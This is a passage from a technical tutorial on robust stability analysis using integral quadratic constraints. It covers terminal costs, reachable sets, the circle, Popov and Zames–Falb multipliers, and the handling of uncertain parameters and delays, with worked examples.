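$$\int_0^T z^\top M z\,dt + \xi(T)^\top Z\,\xi(T) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } T > 0 .$$

A hard constraint is the case $Z = 0$. In the gain example with the phase-shifting filter, setting $Z = 2$ adds back exactly what the filter absorbed.

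Subtracting this inequality from the integrated dissipation inequality gives

$$\eta(T)^\top \left( P - \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & Z \end{bmatrix} \right) \eta(T) + \frac{1}{\gamma}\int_0^T |v|^2 dt \le \gamma\int_0^T |f|^2 dt .$$

Now only the difference in parentheses has to be positive definite. The theorem does not assume that $G$ or $\Delta$ is stable, or that the loop is well-posed.

The same idea works for the Popov term with negative $q$, if we charge the cost to $v(T)$. The area under $\varphi$ is at most $\beta v^2/2$, so adding $|q|\beta v(T)^2/2$ makes the constraint nonnegative at every $T$. In a loop without feedthrough, the corresponding Lyapunov function is

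$$x^\top P x - |q|\int_0^{v}\varphi(s)\,ds ,$$

a quadratic expression plus an integral of the nonlinearity, as in Kalman's work of 1963. It is positive if $x^\top Px > |q|\beta v^2/2$ for all nonzero $x$.

Scherer and Veenman proved that whenever the classical IQC theorem applies with a rational multiplier, a suitable $Z$ exists, even if $\Pi_{22}$ has the wrong sign for the J-spectral result. No earlier dissipation proof had covered multipliers with the wrong sign. To show in that case that $\Delta$ satisfies the constraint with this $Z$, they start with a weakened $\Delta$ that the small-gain theorem covers and strengthen it in finitely many steps, keeping $Z$ fixed. The proof therefore again uses the path from weak to full feedback.

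Their general $Z$ again comes from a Riccati equation, which makes a joint search for $Z$ and the multiplier nonconvex. A bound by Fetzer, Scherer and Veenman avoids this when $\Pi_{22} < 0$ at every frequency. Look for a symmetric matrix $Y$ such that, with $v = 0$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\xi^\top Y\xi + z^\top M z \le 0 \quad \text{for every } u .$$

If $v$ stops at $T$, the filter's later contribution is then at most $\xi(T)^\top Y\xi(T)$. The integral over all time is nonnegative, so the integral up to $T$ is at least $-\xi(T)^\top Y\xi(T)$, and $Y$ can serve as the terminal cost. The condition on $Y$ is an LMI in $Y$ and $M$, so a solver can search for both at once.

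Terminal costs also give information about the state. Scherer and Veenman tested this on a four-state linear system with one unknown constant parameter between $-0.6$ and $5$. They computed an ellipse that contains a two-component output at all times for every disturbance with energy at most one. Multipliers with more filter states gave smaller ellipses. The ellipse from third-order filters could not shrink further, because simulated worst-case disturbances at the parameter value $-0.6$ drove the output to its boundary at five points.

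Others have extended the same accounting to pairs of dynamic components. Khong and colleagues allow both to be nonlinear and prove that the state of the loop converges, without requiring the auxiliary filter states to do so. Repášová and van Waarde (2026), in *A Generalized Stability Theorem for Interconnections of Dissipative Behaviors*, treat two linear systems and add a coupling term to the storage functions. Mechanical structures show why this term helps. If a force $u$ produces a displacement $y$, the power supplied is $u\dot y$. Connect two such structures so that $u_1 = y_2$ and $u_2 = y_1$. Their combined supply is

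$$y_2\dot y_1 + y_1\dot y_2 = \frac{d}{dt}(y_1y_2),$$

which can be positive, so the sum $S_1 + S_2$ of the stored energies may grow. The quantity $S_1 + S_2 - y_1y_2$ cannot grow. The theorem puts its sign condition on this combined quantity, so a single storage function may be negative for some states.

### Reachable sets and regions of attraction

The forward reachable set contains every state the system can be in at time $T$, given a set of initial states and a bound on the disturbances. The region of attraction contains every initial state from which the loop returns to its equilibrium. For nonlinear systems, the inequalities used to prove such results often hold only near the equilibrium, as with the narrower sector bound on tanh. The proof must therefore show that the trajectory never leaves the region where these inequalities hold, usually by considering the first moment at which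 it could leave. This requires a constraint that holds up to that moment, and a soft constraint without a terminal cost gives no bound there.

Yin, Packard and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis Using Dissipation Inequalities for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, carry this out for a nominal system with polynomial equations, which can be nonlinear, in feedback with a $\Delta$ that satisfies an IQC. To their knowledge, this was the first use of IQCs for reachable sets. They look for a function $V(t,x,\xi)$ that is at most zero on the initial set and satisfies

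$$\dot V + z^\top M z \le |w|^2$$

in a chosen region, where the disturbance $w$ has energy below $R^2$. Suppose that $V - \xi^\top Y\xi$ starts at or below zero and reaches $R^2$ for the first time at $T$. Integrating up to $T$ and using the bound with $Y$ gives $V - \xi^\top Y\xi < R^2$ at that same time, which is a contradiction. The states with $V - \xi^\top Y\xi \le R^2$ therefore enclose the reachable set, provided they all lie in the chosen region.

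To find $V$, the researchers restrict it to polynomials and require the relevant expressions to be sums of squares, which can never be negative. For a fixed size of the outer bound, this search is a semidefinite program, and they find the smallest size by bisection.

Their first uncertain example is a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-state nonlinear model, with one coefficient that is constant but unknown within 60% of its nominal value. They enclosed the states reachable after 1.5 time units from a disk of radius 1. Their hard constraint, which is valid for any stable linear time-invariant component with the same gain bound, gave an enclosure of size 1.60, on a scale nearly proportional to area. A soft constraint reduced this to 1.21 by also using the fact that the unknown factor is a real constant, information about $\Delta$ that they would have had to give up here if they had insisted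 on a hard constraint.

They also analyzed the Generic Transport Model, a remote-controlled NASA aircraft at 5.5% of airliner scale. The model has four states: airspeed, angle of attack, pitch rate and pitch angle. The elevator command was subject to a disturbance and to unmodeled linear dynamics with gain at most 0.1 in one case and 0.4 in another. For both cases the program produced an outer bound on the states reachable after 0.4 seconds. They report a computing time of about 8200 seconds for this example. The guarantee applies to a cubic polynomial model based on a fit to NASA's aerodynamic look-up tables, and $\Delta$ does not include the error of that fit.

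The reverse problem is to find initial states from which some controller can bring the system into a target set at a given time. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Backward Reachability using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, compute a set of such states together with the controller. Optimizing the controller and $V$ jointly is a nonconvex problem, so they alternate between the two. Each round certifies a set at least as large as the previous one, but the method may not find the largest possible set.

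On a two-state version of the aircraft model, they let the elevator's effectiveness differ from its nominal value by an unknown constant amount of up to 20%. Over two seconds, they again certified a larger set of initial states with the soft constraint than with the hard one. They also designed a controller to keep a six-state quadrotor model within safe limits for two seconds, with an unknown nonlinear component of gain at most 0.2 acting on the roll command. Computing the certified set took about 18 minutes when $V$ had degree 2 and 10 hours when it had degree 4.

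## Monotone and slope-restricted nonlinearities

The more an engineer knows about a memoryless function $u = \varphi(v)$, the more constraints a proof can use. Saturation, for example, stays in the sector $[0,1]$, keeps the same curve at all times, never decreases and has slope at most 1. The saturation loop without delay shows how much each of these facts is worth. It has $G = -kP$ with

$$P(s) = \frac{s^2}{s^3+2s^2+2s+1} .$$

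### The sector bound alone: the circle criterion

For a function in the sector $[\alpha,\beta]$, condition 3 of the stability theorem becomes

$$1 - (\alpha+\beta)\,\mathrm{Re}\,G(j\omega) + \alpha\beta\,|G(j\omega)|^2 > 0$$

at every frequency, with a margin. If $\alpha < 0 < \beta$, the values of $G(j\omega)$ must stay inside a circle in the complex plane whose diameter runs from $1/\alpha$ to $1/\beta$ on the real axis. This is the circle criterion. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the circle grows into the half-plane $\mathrm{Re}\,G < 1/\beta$.

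For the saturation loop, the test is therefore $\mathrm{Re}\,P(j\omega) > -1/k$, where

$$\mathrm{Re}\,P(j\omega) = \frac{2\omega^4 - \omega^2}{1+\omega^6} .$$

The lowest value is about $-0.1231$, near $\omega = 0.49$, so the test certifies every $k$ below 8.12.

### Time invariance: the Popov criterion

The circle criterion does not use the fact that saturation follows the same curve at all times. The Popov criterion uses it through the integral of $\dot v\,\varphi(v)$ over all time, which is zero for a signal that dies out. If $\varphi$ changed over time, the area under its graph added while $v$ rises could differ from the area subtracted while $v$ falls, so the integral might not be zero.

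Adding $q$ times this integral to the sector constraint gives the condition for the saturation loop:

$$\mathrm{Re}\left[(1+j\omega q)P(j\omega)\right] = \frac{q\,\omega^6 + 2(1-q)\,\omega^4 - \omega^2}{1+\omega^6} > -\frac1k .$$

A negative $q$ makes the dip near $\omega = 0.49$ shallower, but the expression tends to $q$ at high frequency, so $q$ must stay above $-1/k$. The best compromise is $q \approx -0.112$, which raises the limit on $k$ only to about 8.90. Because $q$ is negative, this limit relies on a soft constraint.

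The factor $j\omega q$ grows without bound as $\omega$ increases, but the stability theorem requires bounded multipliers. Megretski and Rantzer avoid this problem by moving a filter $1/(s+1)$ into $\Delta$ and multiplying $G$ by $s+1$ to compensate.

### Monotonicity: the Zames–Falb constraint

Now suppose that $\varphi$ never decreases and $\varphi(0) = 0$. The largest outputs then occur at the same times as the largest inputs, and shifting the outputs in time misaligns them. For example, let $\varphi(v) = v^3$ and let $v$ take the values 1, 3 and 2, with zeros before and after. The outputs are 1, 27 and 8, and multiplying each by its own input and adding gives $1 + 81 + 16 = 98$. If the outputs arrive one step late, the sum is $3 + 54 + 0 = 57$.

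The general proof uses the area $F(v) = \int_0^v \varphi(s)\,ds$. Since $\varphi$ never decreases, $F$ is convex and lies above each of its tangents:

$$F(b) \ge F(a) + \varphi(a)(b-a) .$$

Set $a = v(t-\tau)$ and $b = v(t)$, and integrate over all time. The integrals of $F(v(t))$ and $F(v(t-\tau))$ are equal, because one is a shifted copy of the other. They cancel, which leaves

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} v(t)\,u(t-\tau)\,dt \;\le\; \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} v(t)\,u(t)\,dt \quad \text{for every } \tau .$$

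The tutorial *Zames-Falb Multipliers* (Turner, 2021) presents the result as the area inequality. If $\varphi$ is also odd, then $F$ is even, and setting $b = -v(t)$ shows that the left side is at least the negative of the right side.

A filter combines many shifts. Let $H$ be a filter with impulse response $h$, and add the filtered output to the output itself. Then

$$\int v(t)\left[u(t) + \int h(\tau)\,u(t-\tau)\,d\tau\right]dt \;\ge\; \left(1 - \int |h(\tau)|\,d\tau\right)\int v(t)\,u(t)\,dt \;\ge\; 0$$

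provided that the integral of $|h|$ is at most one. For odd functions this is the only condition. For other monotone functions we have only the upper bound on the shifted integral, so $h$ must also be zero or negative everywhere. (Turner writes $1-H$ instead of $1+H$, which reverses the sign of $h$.) The filter may use future values, because $\tau$ can be negative.

A slope restriction $[0,\beta]$ gives a stronger constraint. Let $\tilde v = v - u/\beta$. Between any two points of the graph, $u$ and $\tilde v$ change in the same direction, so the area inequality also holds with $\tilde v$ in place of $v$. For saturation with $\beta = 1$, $\tilde v$ is zero whenever $|v| \le 1$, although $u$ still varies. The proof survives because $F$ is then $|\tilde v|$, and a line through its corner with any slope between $-1$ and $1$ stays below the graph. The multiplier is

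$$\Pi(j\omega) = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1+H(j\omega) \\ 1+H(-j\omega) & -\tfrac{2}{\beta}\left(1+\mathrm{Re}\,H(j\omega)\right) \end{bmatrix}.$$

With $H = 0$, this constraint reduces to the sector constraint. If the lower slope bound is not zero, a change of variables makes it zero. For the off-center disk described earlier, Krebbekx and colleagues replaced $\sin\theta$, whose slope lies between $-1$ and $1$, with $(\theta + \sin\theta)/2$, whose slope lies between $0$ and $1$.

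According to Turner, Carrasco and Heath's *Zames-Falb multipliers for absolute stability* (2016), R. O'Shea proposed multipliers of this kind in 1966. His mathematics was not quite right, Turner writes in the tutorial, and Zames and P. L. Falb published a rigorous version in 1968. Researchers later proposed other classes of multipliers for slope-restricted functions. Carrasco, Heath and Lanzon showed in *Equivalence between classes of multipliers for slope-restricted nonlinearities* that Zames–Falb multipliers can certify everything that several of these classes can.

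### The saturation loop at every positive gain

Megretski and Rantzer choose $H(s) = -1/(s+1)$. Its impulse response is $h(t) = -e^{-t}$ for $t \ge 0$, and the integral of $|h|$ is exactly one. They introduce it as a multiplier for odd functions, but $h$ is never positive, so the proof does not depend on saturation being odd.

Write $N = 1 + H(j\omega) = j\omega/(1+j\omega)$. With $G = -kP$ and $\beta = 1$, condition 3 requires

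$$-2k\,\mathrm{Re}\left[N^*\left(P + \tfrac1k\right)\right] \le -\varepsilon .$$

The denominator of $P$ factors as $(s+1)(s^2+s+1)$, so $P$ contains $N$ as a factor:

$$P(j\omega) = N\,\frac{j\omega}{1-\omega^2+j\omega}, \qquad N^*P = |N|^2\,\frac{j\omega}{1-\omega^2+j\omega} .$$

Since $|N|^2 = \mathrm{Re}\,N = \omega^2/(1+\omega^2)$, taking real parts gives

$$\mathrm{Re}\left[N^*\left(P+\tfrac1k\right)\right] = \frac{\omega^4}{1+\omega^6} + \frac{\omega^2}{k(1+\omega^2)} .$$

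This is positive for every $k > 0$ and every $\omega \neq 0$. At $\omega = 0$ it is zero, so the margin $\varepsilon$ is still missing. Adding the sector constraint with weight $1/(2k)$ supplies it. The extra term is $\frac{1}{2k}(\mathrm{Re}\,P + \frac1k)$, and its negative part is at most $\omega^2/(2k(1+\omega^6))$. Because $1+\omega^6 \ge \tfrac34(1+\omega^2)$, the second term above outweighs it. The sum is at least $1/(2k^2)$, so condition 3 holds with $\varepsilon = 1/k$, and the loop is stable for every positive $k$. (With a delay in the loop, the range becomes finite again.)

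The multiplier works by changing the phase of $P(j\omega)$. At low frequency $P(j\omega)$ is close to the negative real axis, and $N^*$ turns it by almost 90 degrees. At high frequency $P(j\omega)$ needs no phase change, and $N^*$ hardly turns it. No Zames–Falb multiplier can turn the phase by more than 90 degrees, because $|H(j\omega)| \le 1$ makes the real part of $1+H(j\omega)$ nonnegative.

### Constant offsets and periodic inputs

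A multiplier that is valid only for odd functions does not guarantee that a gain bound still holds when a constant disturbance moves the resting point to $v_0$. Deviations $d$ from that point pass through $\varphi(v_0+d) - \varphi(v_0)$, which is monotone but usually not odd. Heath, Das and Carrasco (2025), in *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities*, prove that a multiplier for general monotone functions guarantees the same gain bound around every constant resting point.

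If the reference signal $v_0(t)$ varies, the function that acts on the deviations varies too. The areas $F$ at times $t$ and $t-\tau$ then belong to different functions and no longer cancel. If the reference has period $T$, they still cancel when $\tau$ is a whole multiple of $T$. D. Altshuller used multipliers built only from these shifts. Heath and colleagues show that, of the Zames–Falb multipliers for general monotone functions, only these remain valid for every monotone function that varies in time with period $T$. When one of them certifies the loop and a response of period $T$ exists, that response is unique and attracts all others. The loop can be certified this way for every period only if it also satisfies the circle criterion.

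A loop that passes only the ordinary Zames–Falb test can therefore respond to a sine wave in unexpected ways. Heath and colleagues discuss examples where the response appears to settle into chaos or an oscillation at a fraction of the input frequency. The test does guarantee that weak noise has a weak effect if the other inputs have finite energy. With a general multiplier, this guarantee also holds around a constant input.

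### Discrete time and the off-by-one constraint

In discrete time, we can collect the inputs and outputs in vectors $v$ and $u$. The matrices $M$ that satisfy $u^\top M v \ge 0$ for every monotone $\varphi$ are the doubly hyperdominant ones, whose off-diagonal entries are zero or negative and whose rows and columns all have nonnegative sums.

To see why they work, write $M = cI - S$, where $c$ is at least the largest diagonal entry of $M$. Then $S$ has no negative entries, and its rows and columns sum to at most $c$. By a standard theorem, $S/c$ is a weighted average of matrices that pair each output with at most one input and each input with at most one output. By the tangent argument, no such pairing gives a larger total than pairing each output with its own input.

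Other matrices fail. Suppose $M_{ij} > 0$ for some $i \ne j$. Let $v_j = -1$, let $v_i$ be a tiny positive number, and set the other inputs to zero. Choose $\varphi$ to be zero for negative inputs and rise to 1 at $v_i$. Then $u^\top M v$ is close to $-M_{ij}$, which is negative. A similar choice rules out negative row and column sums.

The simplest constraint of this kind that compares different times has ones on the diagonal and $-1$ just below it:

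$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad u^\top M v = \sum_t u_t\,(v_t - v_{t-1}) \ge 0 ,$$

with $v_{-1} = 0$. Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014), in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, call it the off-by-one constraint. With slope restriction $[0,\beta]$ it becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k} u_t\left[\beta(v_t - v_{t-1}) - (u_t - u_{t-1})\right] \ge 0 .$$

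Their proof defines $q_t = \beta F(v_t) - \tfrac12 u_t^2$, which is nonnegative because of the slope restriction. Each term of the sum is at least $q_t - q_{t-1}$. These differences add up to $q_k \ge 0$, so the constraint holds at every $k$ and is hard. The argument also works in several dimensions when $u_t$ is the gradient of a convex function at $v_t$, measured from its minimum. Lessard and colleagues use it in this form to analyze optimization algorithms.

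### Searching for the multiplier

For a time-invariant filter, $M$ is constant along its diagonals, so a few numbers $m_i$ describe it:

$$M(z) = \sum_{i=-n}^{n} m_i z^{-i}, \qquad m_0 = 1, \qquad \sum_{i\neq 0} |m_i| < 1 ,$$

where $z^{-i}$ is a delay of $i$ steps. For general monotone functions, every $m_i$ with $i \ne 0$ must also be zero or negative. Carrasco, Heath and colleagues (2018), in *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers*, let a semidefinite program choose these numbers. For odd functions they split each $m_i$ into a positive and a negative part, which makes the condition on the sum linear. The discrete-time KYP lemma turns the frequency condition into an LMI in the $m_i$ and one symmetric matrix. The slope limit $\beta$ multiplies the $m_i$, so they fix $\beta$, solve the program, and find the largest feasible $\beta$ by bisection.

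Limiting the multiplier to finitely many delays loses nothing in principle. If any time-invariant Zames–Falb multiplier meets the frequency condition, its distant terms are small enough that dropping them still leaves some margin.

Two of their six test plants are discrete-time loops described earlier: the loop with the four-step cycle (slopes rescaled here to match) and the two-state loop that cycles only when its saturation limits are unequal. The table gives the largest slope that each test allows.

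| Test | Four-step loop | Two-state loop |
|---|---|---|
| Circle criterion | 0.079 | 0.651 |
| Tsypkin criterion, a discrete-time relative of Popov's | 0.380 | 0.651 |
| Zames–Falb, general functions | 1.303 | 0.912 |
| Zames–Falb, odd functions | 1.353 | 1.087 |
| Constant gains only (not a stability proof) | 3.61 | 1.087 |

For the four-step loop, the general test comes within 5% of a slope at which the loop is known to oscillate. For the two-state loop, only the odd test reaches slope 1, where unequal limits produce the cycle. Across the six plants, the odd test comes within 0.01% of the constant-gain limit for three and stays below half of it for the other three.

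Longer multipliers eventually stop improving the result. For odd functions, the first loop's result was best at 28 steps in each direction and slightly worse at 100. Carrasco and colleagues attribute the decline to numerical error in the larger matrices. *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails* (Kharitenko, 2026) gives a stable loop that has no suitable multiplier of any length.

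In continuous time the unknown is a whole function $h$. A common approach fixes the poles and searches over weights:

$$H(s) = -\sum_i w_i\left(\frac{p_i}{s+p_i}\right)^{k_i}.$$

The impulse response of each fraction is nonnegative and integrates to one, so $w_i \ge 0$ and $\sum_i w_i \le 1$ are sufficient. For odd functions, the weights can have either sign. The condition $\sum_i |w_i| \le 1$ is then sufficient but can be stricter than necessary, because terms of opposite sign partly cancel.

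Another approach lets the solver choose the poles of a filter about as complex as the plant, but it has to replace the integral of $|h|$ with an upper bound, which Turner describes as extremely conservative in some cases. A third builds the filter from pure delays. Carrasco and colleagues convert the plant to discrete time, search for a multiplier there, and replace each one-step delay in it with a delay of one sampling period. They then look for the largest slope for which the resulting multiplier satisfies the continuous-time condition. In 2021 Turner thought it was too early to call any approach the best.

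### The same function on several channels

A neural network may apply the same tanh to hundreds of signals at once. If $u_i = \varphi(v_i)$ with one monotone $\varphi$ for all channels, outputs of one channel can be paired with inputs of another. For two channels, monotonicity gives

$$(u_1-u_2)(v_1-v_2) \ge 0 ,$$

which is $u^\top M v \ge 0$ with ones on the diagonal of $M$ and $-1$ elsewhere. This can fail if the channels use different functions.

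More generally, $M$ can be any doubly hyperdominant matrix whose rows and columns stand for channels instead of time steps. *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems* (Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues, 2025) treats the entries of $M$ as unknowns in the LMI. If $\varphi$ is odd, off-diagonal entries can have either sign, as long as each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and likewise for its column. With 100 channels, $M$ has 10,000 entries, while separate sector bounds need only 100 weights.

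Such constraints can also compare different channels at different times. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) develops one for the rectified linear unit (ReLU) and applies the constraint to recurrent neural networks. A ReLU passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

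## Delays, changing parameters and unmodeled dynamics

The constraints for saturation and similar functions come from the shape of a fixed graph. A delay or an unmodeled vibration has no such graph, because its output depends on past inputs, and the graph of a drifting parameter changes over time. For these components the engineer starts from other facts, such as bounds on the gain, the length of a delay, or how fast a parameter can change.

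### Unmodeled linear dynamics

Suppose $\Delta$ is linear, time-invariant and stable, with gain at most 1. If the known bound varies with frequency, the engineer moves a filter of that size into $G$, which leaves a component of gain 1. A linear time-invariant component acts on each frequency separately, so $|\hat u(j\omega)| \le |\hat v(j\omega)|$ at every $\omega$. Multiplying by any bounded weight $x(\omega) \ge 0$ and integrating gives

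$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x(\omega)\left(|\hat v|^2 - |\hat u|^2\right)d\omega \ge 0 .$$

The constraint contains no phase information. If $\Delta$ may be nonlinear or time-varying, $x$ must be constant, because such a component can absorb energy at one frequency and return it at another.

The weight makes no difference for a single $\Delta$ with one input and one output, because condition 3 becomes $x(|G|^2 - 1) < 0$ and $x$ cancels. The weight matters when the loop contains several uncertain components.

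### Stacking several blocks

Let $\Delta$ consist of two components, with $u_1 = \Delta_1(v_1)$ and $u_2 = \Delta_2(v_2)$, which satisfy the IQCs defined by $\Pi^{(1)}$ and $\Pi^{(2)}$. Adding the two inequalities gives one IQC for the whole of $\Delta$. With the signals in the order $(v_1, v_2, u_1, u_2)$, its multiplier is

$$\Pi = \begin{bmatrix} \Pi^{(1)}_{11} & 0 & \Pi^{(1)}_{12} & 0 \\ 0 & \Pi^{(2)}_{11} & 0 & \Pi^{(2)}_{12} \\ \Pi^{(1)*}_{12} & 0 & \Pi^{(1)}_{22} & 0 \\ 0 & \Pi^{(2)*}_{12} & 0 & \Pi^{(2)}_{22} \end{bmatrix}.$$

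The zeros mean that the proof assumes no relation between the components. Each component has its own weights, and the solver finds all the weights together.

Consider a loop in which one path passes slow signals and the other passes fast ones:

$$v_1 = \frac{k}{s+1}\,u_2, \qquad v_2 = \frac{s}{s+1}\,u_1 .$$

If both components are linear and time-invariant with gain at most 1, stacking their constraints with weights $x_1$ and $x_2$ turns condition 3 into

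$$\frac{k^2}{1+\omega^2} < \frac{x_2}{x_1} < \frac{1+\omega^2}{\omega^2} .$$

A ratio that varies with frequency can satisfy this whenever $k\omega/(1+\omega^2) < 1$ at every $\omega$, which means $k < 2$. This limit is exact, because $\Delta_1 = \Delta_2 = 1$ produces an undamped oscillation at $k = 2$. A constant ratio must lie between $k^2$ and 1, so it certifies stability only for $k < 1$.

### Constant parameters

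Now let $u = \delta v$, where $\delta$ is an unknown real constant between $-1$ and $1$, such as a scaled error in a mass or a stiffness. Besides the gain bound, we know that $\delta$ shifts no phases. Megretski and Rantzer express both facts with the multiplier

$$\Pi(j\omega) = \begin{bmatrix} X(j\omega) & Y(j\omega) \\ Y(j\omega)^* & -X(j\omega) \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X = X^* \ge 0, \quad Y = -Y^* .$$

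When we substitute $\hat u = \delta\hat v$, the terms with $Y$ cancel because $\delta$ is real, leaving $(1-\delta^2)\,\hat v^*X\hat v$, which is nonnegative. If the same parameter appears in several places, $v$ is a vector and $X$ and $Y$ are full matrices that also couple the channels.

For a single channel, $Y = jy$ with $y$ real. The complex values of $\delta$ that satisfy the constraint at one frequency then form a disk whose boundary passes through $-1$ and $1$. Changing $y/X$ moves the center up or down the imaginary axis. The intersection of all these disks is the real interval $[-1,1]$, but the solver picks only one disk at each frequency, so the proof also covers some non-real values of $\delta$.

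A lightly damped spring shows how much the term with $Y$ can add:

$$\ddot x + 0.1\,\dot x + (1 + a\delta)\,x = 0 .$$

Here $G(s) = -a/(s^2+0.1s+1)$, which has a sharp resonance. The gain bound alone certifies only $a$ below about 0.1. But at the resonance $G(j\omega)$ is almost purely imaginary, so multiplying it by a real $\delta$ cannot produce the real value required for an oscillation. With $Y$, the test certifies every $a < 1$. This limit is exact because at $a = 1$, setting $\delta = -1$ cancels the spring term.

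### Parameters that change arbitrarily fast

If $\delta(t)$ may change at any speed, the same calculation still works at each moment, provided $X$ and $Y$ are constant real matrices with $X = X^\top \ge 0$ and $Y = -Y^\top$. For a single channel, this forces $Y = 0$ and leaves only the gain bound. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because varying a parameter can itself cause instability. For example, varying the spring's stiffness by 30% at twice its natural frequency makes the oscillation grow, as with the child on the swing.

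The two-path loop also becomes less stable. Suppose both parameters equal the same square wave, switching rapidly between $-1$ and $1$. The first parameter turns a slow signal into a fast one, the high-pass filter passes it almost unchanged, and the second parameter turns it back into a slow one. The loop then approximately follows $\dot v_1 = (k-1)v_1$, so $v_1$ grows for every $k > 1$. The constant weights therefore gave the right limit for fast variation.

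Constant weights are also exact in the more general case where the blocks can be any linear time-varying system of bounded gain. Shamma proved this in 1994, according to *Robust Stability Analysis for Structured Uncertainties with Bounded Variation Rates* (Köroğlu and Scherer, 2005). In 1995 Poolla and Tikku proved that frequency-dependent weights are exact if such blocks vary arbitrarily slowly. Both results need technical assumptions.

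The bound on a parameter may change during a finite time interval. *Finite Horizon Robustness Analysis of LTV Systems Using Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2017) lets the matrix $M$ in the time-domain constraint vary with time, which helps with time-varying parameters. For instance, if $|\delta(t)| \le \beta(t)$, then $\beta(t)^2v^2 - u^2 \ge 0$ at every moment.

### Slowly varying parameters

Many parameters change gradually. For example, the parameters of electrical machines drift smoothly with temperature and magnetic saturation (Nguyen Tien, Scherer and Scherpen, 2008, *IQC-based robust stability analysis for LPV control of doubly-fed induction generators*). Suppose $|\delta(t)| \le 1$ and $|\dot\delta(t)| \le d$.

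A frequency weight amounts to passing $v$ and $u$ through a filter $H$. For a constant $\delta$, multiplying before or after the filter gives the same result. For a varying $\delta$, the results differ by the commutator, $\delta H - H\delta$. If $H$ is causal with impulse response $h$, then

$$\left(\delta H v - H\delta v\right)(t) = \int_0^\infty h(s)\left[\delta(t) - \delta(t-s)\right]v(t-s)\,ds .$$

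The bracket is at most $2$ and at most $ds$ in size, so the gain of the commutator is at most

$$\gamma = \int_0^\infty |h(s)|\,\min(2,\,ds)\,ds .$$

A constant term in $H$ commutes with $\delta$ and adds nothing to $\gamma$. Since $u = \delta v$, it follows that $\|Hu\| \le \|Hv\| + \gamma\|v\|$. Squaring gives, for any $\rho > 0$,

$$\|Hu\|^2 \le (1+\rho)\left(\|Hv\|^2 + \frac{\gamma^2}{\rho}\|v\|^2\right),$$

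which is an IQC. Megretski and Rantzer derive a similar one that replaces the term with $Y$.

These constraints lie between those for constant parameters and those for fast ones. As $d$ goes to zero, $\gamma$ goes to zero for any $h$ that decays fast enough. We can then let $\rho$ go to zero too, which recovers the free frequency weight $|H|^2$. When $d$ is large, $\gamma$ approaches twice the integral of $|h|$, and the penalty usually outweighs the benefit of filtering. If $H$ is constant, $\gamma = 0$ at every $d$, and the constraint reduces to the gain bound for fast parameters.

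The two-path loop shows the transition. Give $\delta_2$ a constant weight and $\delta_1$ a filter close to $H(s) = s/(s+1)$, for which $\gamma = d(1-e^{-2/d})$. Condition 3 then holds if some $\rho > 0$ satisfies

$$\sqrt{1+\rho}\left(1 + \frac{\gamma^2}{\rho}\right) < \frac{2}{k} .$$

This certifies rates up to about $d = 0.55$ at $k = 1.1$, 0.23 at $k = 1.5$, and 0.037 at $k = 1.9$. Below $k = 1$, a constant filter certifies every rate, and at $k = 2$ even constant parameters can destabilize the loop. Only $\delta_1$ needs a rate limit here. Other filters might certify faster variation.

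The number $\gamma$ is a crude summary of the commutator. If $H(s) = C(sI-A)^{-1}B + D$, differentiating the states of the two filtered signals gives the exact formula

$$\delta H - H\delta = C(sI-A)^{-1}\;\dot\delta\;(sI-A)^{-1}B ,$$

where the signal passes through the right-hand filter first. This is the swapping lemma. It isolates the unknown $\dot\delta$ between two known filters, so a proof can use the fact that the commutator is weak at some frequencies. Köroğlu and Scherer extend the lemma to matrix-valued blocks in discrete time and turn it into a semidefinite program that also chooses how to weight the commutator terms. Jönsson (1996), in *Robustness Analysis of Uncertain and Nonlinear Systems*, obtained a version of the Popov criterion for coefficients that vary slowly within a polytope.

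Multiplying a signal by a parameter with a known period $T$ moves energy only between frequencies that differ by a multiple of $2\pi/T$. For such a parameter, even if it varies quickly, Megretski and Rantzer therefore allow any weights $X$ and $Y$ from the constant case that repeat every $2\pi/T$ in frequency.

### Constant delays

For an unknown constant delay $\theta$ between 0 and $\theta_0$, use the difference $u(t) = v(t-\theta) - v(t)$ as before. In the frequency domain, $\hat u = (e^{-j\omega\theta} - 1)\hat v$, and

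$$|e^{-j\omega\theta} - 1|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\omega\theta = 4\sin^2(\omega\theta/2) .$$

This grows with $\theta$ until $\omega\theta = \pi$, where the delayed sine wave is exactly opposite to the original. The largest value over all permitted delays is therefore

$$\psi_*(\omega\theta_0) = \begin{cases} 4\sin^2(\omega\theta_0/2), & \omega\theta_0 < \pi, \\ 4, & \omega\theta_0 \ge \pi . \end{cases}$$

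A delay is linear and time-invariant, so we can again choose any weight $x(\omega) \ge 0$, and $x\,(\psi_*|\hat v|^2 - |\hat u|^2) \ge 0$ holds at every frequency.

The stability theorem accepts this constraint as it stands, but the semidefinite program does not. The KYP lemma needs a filter with finitely many states, whose frequency response is a ratio of polynomials, and $\psi_*$ is not such a ratio. Megretski and Rantzer replace it with

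$$\psi_0(z) = \frac{z^2 + 0.08z^4}{1 + 0.13z^2 + 0.02z^4}, \qquad z = \omega\theta_0 ,$$

which is never smaller than $\psi_*$ and exceeds its maximum of 4 by at most about 12%. (Their list of constraints once gives the argument as $\omega\theta_0/2$. That must be a slip, since the bound would then be only a quarter of the true value at low frequency.)

This constraint does not depend on the direction of the phase shift. A delay also preserves energy at every frequency, $|\hat v + \hat u| = |\hat v|$. Adding this as a second constraint helps, but the two together still allow a component that advances signals by up to $\theta_0$.

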